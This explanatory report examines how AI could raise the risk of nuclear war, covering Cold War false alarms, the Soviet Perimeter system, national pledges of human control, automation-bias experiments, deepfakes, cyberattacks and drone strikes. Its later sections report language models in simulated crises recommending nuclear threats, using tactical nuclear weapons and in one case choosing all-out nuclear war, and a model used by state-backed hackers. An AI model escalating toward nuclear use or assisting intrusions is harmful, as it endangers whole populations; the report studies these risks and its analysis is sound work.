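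AI analysis might have helped somewhat in the Cold War cases, but less than one would hope. A program trained on enough examples of reflected sunlight might have dismissed the 1983 signals, but the alignment that caused them was rare and Oko had been in service for less than a year, so the program would have had few examples to learn from. In 1979 the false data simulated a Soviet attack, so a program that compared them with the expected signs of one might have rated an attack as more likely than the officers did. In June 1980 the faulty chip was in the equipment that sent out NORAD's results after the analysis had finished, so better analysis would not have changed the numbers on the screens. Comparing that equipment's input with its output would have caught the error, and NORAD added such a check without using AI.

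The Pentagon wants to go further than filtering. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit published a request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, for AI that combines satellite, radar and other sensor data with intelligence reports and produces alerts with a confidence score. Results should appear within five seconds, and the alerts should be usable by human analysts or automated processes. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the system mainly as help for overworked missile defence crews. The request does not mention nuclear command, but nuclear early warning also depends on satellites and radars. The software must show its reasoning and where its data came from, and a record of the data's origin would have exposed the 1979 simulation.

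Combining the data could also remove the benefit of having two sensors. In the earlier illustration, a joint warning from two independent sensors had a 99% probability of being real. If officers see only the combined result, and the program falsely reports an attack on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years, that probability falls back to about 50%. Nobody could confirm an error rate that low by observing the program in use, and simulations cover only the conditions that somebody thought to simulate. Officers would keep the independent check only if they could see each sensor's data separately.

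Shared faults of this kind, and the problems that come with added complexity, carry over from Cold War systems to AI, which is probably more opaque. In 1980 an officer could telephone NORAD and learn that the sensors showed nothing. Podvig asks what such a call would achieve if the people at NORAD did not know how an AI program had produced its assessment. For the same reason, he doubts that a human in the loop, a person who must authorise any action, guarantees much. Officers who had direct sensor data still gave weight to a screen of random numbers. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, although the officers did not believe the numbers and were following procedures that required them to act on the display anyway.

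The Soviet satellites are a closer precedent for military AI than the failed chip, because they worked as designed under conditions their designers had not foreseen. The chip produced nonsense, and engineers could replace it. A trained model given unfamiliar data may produce a believable, detailed assessment that is wrong, with no broken part to find, and every copy of the model may make the same mistake.

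### How close the close calls came

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed the known nuclear crises and technical incidents in 2017 and argued that writers had exaggerated the danger, and that the world has avoided nuclear war because leaders were cautious and safeguards worked. But *Too Close for Comfort*, which the British think tank Chatham House published in 2014, examined 13 cases and found that individuals had several times prevented disaster by using their own judgment, sometimes against the rules. Benoît Pelopidas, a co-author, has since argued that luck deserves more of the credit, because some good outcomes depended on things that nobody controlled.

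The June 1980 alarms mostly support Tertrais. NORAD rejected the first warning within three minutes, and nobody had to break a rule or guess. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war, though GAO wrote that the recent false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". The safeguards did not stop the alert once everyone knew it was false. Wright adds that the Soviet Union was then testing 50 to 60 missiles a year, and that a test launch during the alarm might have seemed to confirm it. If the tests came at random times, the chance of one falling within a given 33 minutes was about one in 300.

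The November 1979 false alert is harder to classify. Officers used sensor data to find the error before anyone did anything irreversible. But the attack on the screens looked real, and the safeguards could not prevent the political effects. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The National Security Archive shows that Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought Washington's reply was insulting. He was also disturbed by how complacently officials handled false alerts.

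Pelopidas has the stronger argument about Petrov's decision, which depended on the system reporting only five missiles. If the clouds had produced hundreds of false launches, or if Petrov had been looking at the simulated attack of 1979, the same reasoning would have suggested that the attack was real, so he was lucky in the evidence he saw. A different decision would not necessarily have led to war, however. Podvig argues that at least three higher command centres would still have assessed the warning, and that Soviet plans at the time required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before the Soviet Union launched any missiles.

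## Six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely

Maas and colleagues present their six routes to nuclear war as hypothetical scenarios and do not estimate how likely any of them is. The first involves AI in nuclear command, and the last involves AI almost anywhere else in the armed forces.

### AI that makes launch or targeting decisions

A state could allow software to authorise a launch, or to choose targets and plan the strike after a leader has ordered one, without anybody checking the result. The main danger is accidental escalation if a fault causes a launch. Maas and colleagues found that few states were interested in such automation. Some American commentators wanted an AI system that would retaliate if an attack killed the leadership, but senior US defence officials had ruled it out. Some researchers doubted that AI could learn to find targets such as mobile missile launchers,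 because there are too few reliable images to train it on.

The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, before modern AI existed. Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, but those explosions might kill everyone with the authority to order a reply. Perimeter was meant to make a reply possible even then. Blair (1993), an American expert on nuclear command, recounts that US intelligence tracked an exercise of the system on 13 November 1984, when the Soviets fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. The system entered service in 1985.

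Soviet leaders could switch Perimeter on in a crisis. Its sensors looked for the ground shocks, flashes and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If the sensors detected an attack, the system checked its communication links to the General Staff in Moscow. If the links still worked and no more signs of attack appeared for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down, assuming that someone alive could still give the order to launch. If the links had failed, authority to launch passed to three duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command missiles, which would fly high over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, even those whose crews had died. Beudot describes the sensors, duty officers and command missiles in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. The details of the link check are less certain because they come from HFUnderground's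 *Dead Hand System*, a page on a hobbyists' wiki.

Blair wrote that Perimeter would launch automatically if the top commanders were dead or cut off, while Maas and colleagues call it semi-automatic because a few people remained involved. The difference may have been small in practice, because officers in a sealed bunker, out of contact with Moscow, would have had almost no way to check the sensor readings.

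There is also an argument that Perimeter made war less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes two Soviet veterans of the programme, from *Wired* magazine, who said its purpose was to stop leaders from launching too early. Leaders who are sure they can retaliate can wait when a warning looks doubtful. But the system also shifted some of the risk to the sensors and communication links, which were not fully independent checks. A single accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow might have set off the sensors and cut the links at the same time.

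### What the pledges of human control cover

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the wording of these pledges. Some cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover "informing and executing" it. A pledge about the decision alone would let AI inform it by doing the work of an analyst who judges whether a radar signal is a missile, and execute it by doing the work of a submarine crew that carries out the order.

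| State | Pledge | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions (May 2026) | Informing, deciding and executing |
| Britain, France | Human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on use (August 2022, with the United States; France cited it again in 2026) | Informing, deciding and executing |
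| Pakistan | Endorsed nearly the same wording at a summit in South Korea (2024) | Informing, deciding and executing |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024, with the United States); human control of weapon systems (November 2025) | Deciding, and control of the weapons |
| India | Human control of decisions regarding nuclear weapons (February 2026) | Deciding |
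| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field (2026) | Unclear |

The US Congress adopted narrower wording than the executive branch. A defence law of December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of" the president's nuclear decisions. This wording covers how a decision is carried out, but not the information the president uses to make it.

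The newest commitment is also the vaguest. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which leaves open what counts as major (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Bessent was speaking to CNBC, and neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two governments could work out the details through the AI safety channel they agreed on in September (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

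According to the Arms Control Association, nuclear states had not agreed on any definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations as of July 2026, and the major ones were not discussing how to put the principle into practice. Even the broadest pledges do not specify which actions are "critical" to informing a decision. A government could reasonably claim to have kept every pledge in the table even if an AI program rated an attack as 95% likely and drew up three possible responses, an officer approved the output, and the president had a few minutes to pick a response without seeing any sensor data. The pledges also do not limit AI in conventional forces that might attack nuclear ones, and outsiders cannot check whether a state is complying.

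### People deciding under pressure

AI could raise the risk of war even if people still make every decision. Maas and colleagues expect it to speed up conflicts, which would leave leaders less time to discover that a report is wrong. Inadvertent and accidental escalation would then be more likely. A government might rush just because it believed its rival had faster AI.

AI already speeds up analysis in conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, the US military's Maven Smart System gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. In a nuclear crisis, leaders could use the time saved to think, or they could act sooner.

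They might also ask a language model for advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models from US and Chinese developers what a state should do in 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 about escalation, the options were to avoid escalating, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers varied which nuclear-armed state the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers across all 151 scenarios.

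Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude never did. Threats were much more common. The share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The average across all models was 31% when the state was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Telling the model that the state's survival was at stake, and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, raised the share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM.

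The models' answers also varied between runs. They were the same in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might be different.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. A player's action reached all-out nuclear war three times, once by Gemini's deliberate choice and twice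 because of simulated accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Deadlines seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, although Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different plots.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, and its results differ partly because each of Payne's games gave it many chances to use nuclear weapons. The games averaged about 16 turns, and a player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of games that long. The rest of the difference probably comes from the design of Payne's game, which had a winner, a hostile opponent and often a time limit.

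The results of both studies are better evidence of the advice a leader might get from these particular models than of the decision the leader would make. Neither study shows what a government would do. A model loses nothing if its simulated country is destroyed, and in Payne's games it decided alone, whereas a government has advisers and allies, can wait for more intelligence, and can telephone the other side. The benchmark did not let models ask for more information or send a private signal, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'.

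Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a few seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI program or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. When the advice came from AI, people who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20% of the time, those with moderate experience 25%, and those with the most experience 16%. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people trust it more, though changing the answer was often the right thing to do.

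Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for other differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% and 18%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials. Failing to follow correct advice can also be deadly; according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

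These results suggest that training could help the officers who staff warning centres. But Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", and most heads of government have had no such training. Identifying aircraft in a survey is also very different from judging whether a nuclear attack is under way. *AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis, came closer to that situation. It put participants in a position like Stanislav Petrov's, with an AI adviser, and reports evidence of automation bias.

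### AI in systems next to nuclear command

Nuclear forces depend on power grids, intelligence databases and the vehicles that move warheads. An AI failure in any of these could contribute to accidental escalation, or to inadvertent escalation if it gave commanders wrong information. Maas and colleagues take this point from Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae, who warned that researchers had focused on technology inside nuclear command and neglected the systems around it.

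The US plans to integrate nuclear command and control with a network that would link the sensors and weapons of all its armed services and use AI to help sort the data. The Pentagon calls the programme Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Its strategy, a summary of which was published in March 2022, lists the nuclear integration as one of five lines of effort.

If conventional and nuclear forces share a command network, an AI error in the conventional part could reach nuclear commanders. An enemy trying to blind US conventional forces might also accidentally damage nuclear communications, and Washington could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. But a larger network gives commanders more ways to get a message through if an attack destroys some of the links. Whether sharing a network is dangerous depends partly on how much remains separate. In June 1980, officers could reject the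 false numbers on their screens because the satellites and radars had their own direct lines.

### False or confusing information

AI makes it easier to fake a recording of a general or a president. A leader who believed the fake might escalate inadvertently. If a third country had made the fake to provoke escalation, the escalation would be catalytic.

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days in May 2025. During the fighting, a video circulated that seemed to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. The investigative group Bellingcat found that someone had used AI to alter footage of a 2024 press conference. The clip got hundreds of thousands of views, and several Indian news outlets reported it as genuine.

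There is no sign that either government made a military decision because of the video. Pakistan knew how many aircraft it had lost, and India had its own radar and pilots. The fake was more likely to affect the public, whose anger or triumph can make it harder for a government to back down. A fake order to prepare nuclear weapons would be more dangerous, because the other side might not have time to check it.

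### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

AI can help attackers find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems faster. An attack on nuclear command might disable warning systems or, in the worst case, lead to an unauthorised launch. Even an intruder who only wanted to spy could cause inadvertent escalation, since the victim may not be able to tell spying from preparations for sabotage, or quickly identify the intruder. That uncertainty also makes catalytic escalation easier.

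In 2023 Maas and colleagues wrote that there was no evidence of states systematically using AI-enabled cyberweapons. Espionage has since moved towards systematic use of AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of a campaign against about 30 organisations, and broken into a few of them. Other reports from 2025 and 2026 describe state-backed groups using AI to research targets and write malicious code and deceptive messages.

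These reports are about ordinary computer networks. Nuclear command systems are more isolated and often older, so a successful attack on a company is weak evidence that attackers could get into them. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair the same weaknesses, and Maas and colleagues were unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

### Weaker strategic stability and arms racing

Strategic stability means that no nuclear state sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. It depends largely on each side being confident that enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate. Maas and colleagues warn that cheap autonomous drones could track missile submarines well enough to make a first strike tempting, which could lead to intentional escalation. Drones waiting near a rival's nuclear forces could also look like preparation for an attack, even if they were only there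 for surveillance.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones, which its agents had smuggled into Russia and launched from lorries near the runways. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, including strategic bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. US officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Pilots flew the drones remotely, and Ukraine's security service said AI could take over if the signal failed.

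Russia's nuclear doctrine, which it had revised the previous November, allows a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. The attack shows that cheap drones can destroy part of a nuclear force deep inside a country, and that this need not lead to nuclear war. But it was a fairly mild test. Russia had been using the bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, so the motive was obvious, and most of its nuclear warheads were on submarines and land-based missiles that the drones did not threaten. A similar attack on mobile missile launchers, during a crisis with the United States, would look more like preparation for a first strike.

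Russia and the United States now have fewer ways to reassure each other. New START, the treaty that limited each of them to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. On-site inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Without inspections and regular exchanges of data, each side has to rely more on its own surveillance and has more reason to want AI that improves that surveillance.

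Maas and colleagues also fear that states racing for an advantage will deploy AI before making it safe. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, calls this "technology roulette". Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a military has skipped a test, so there is little evidence for this part of the argument. The danger would be greatest if a system deployed too early handled warning data or tracked nuclear forces. None of the pledges of human control requires a state to test such a system before using it.
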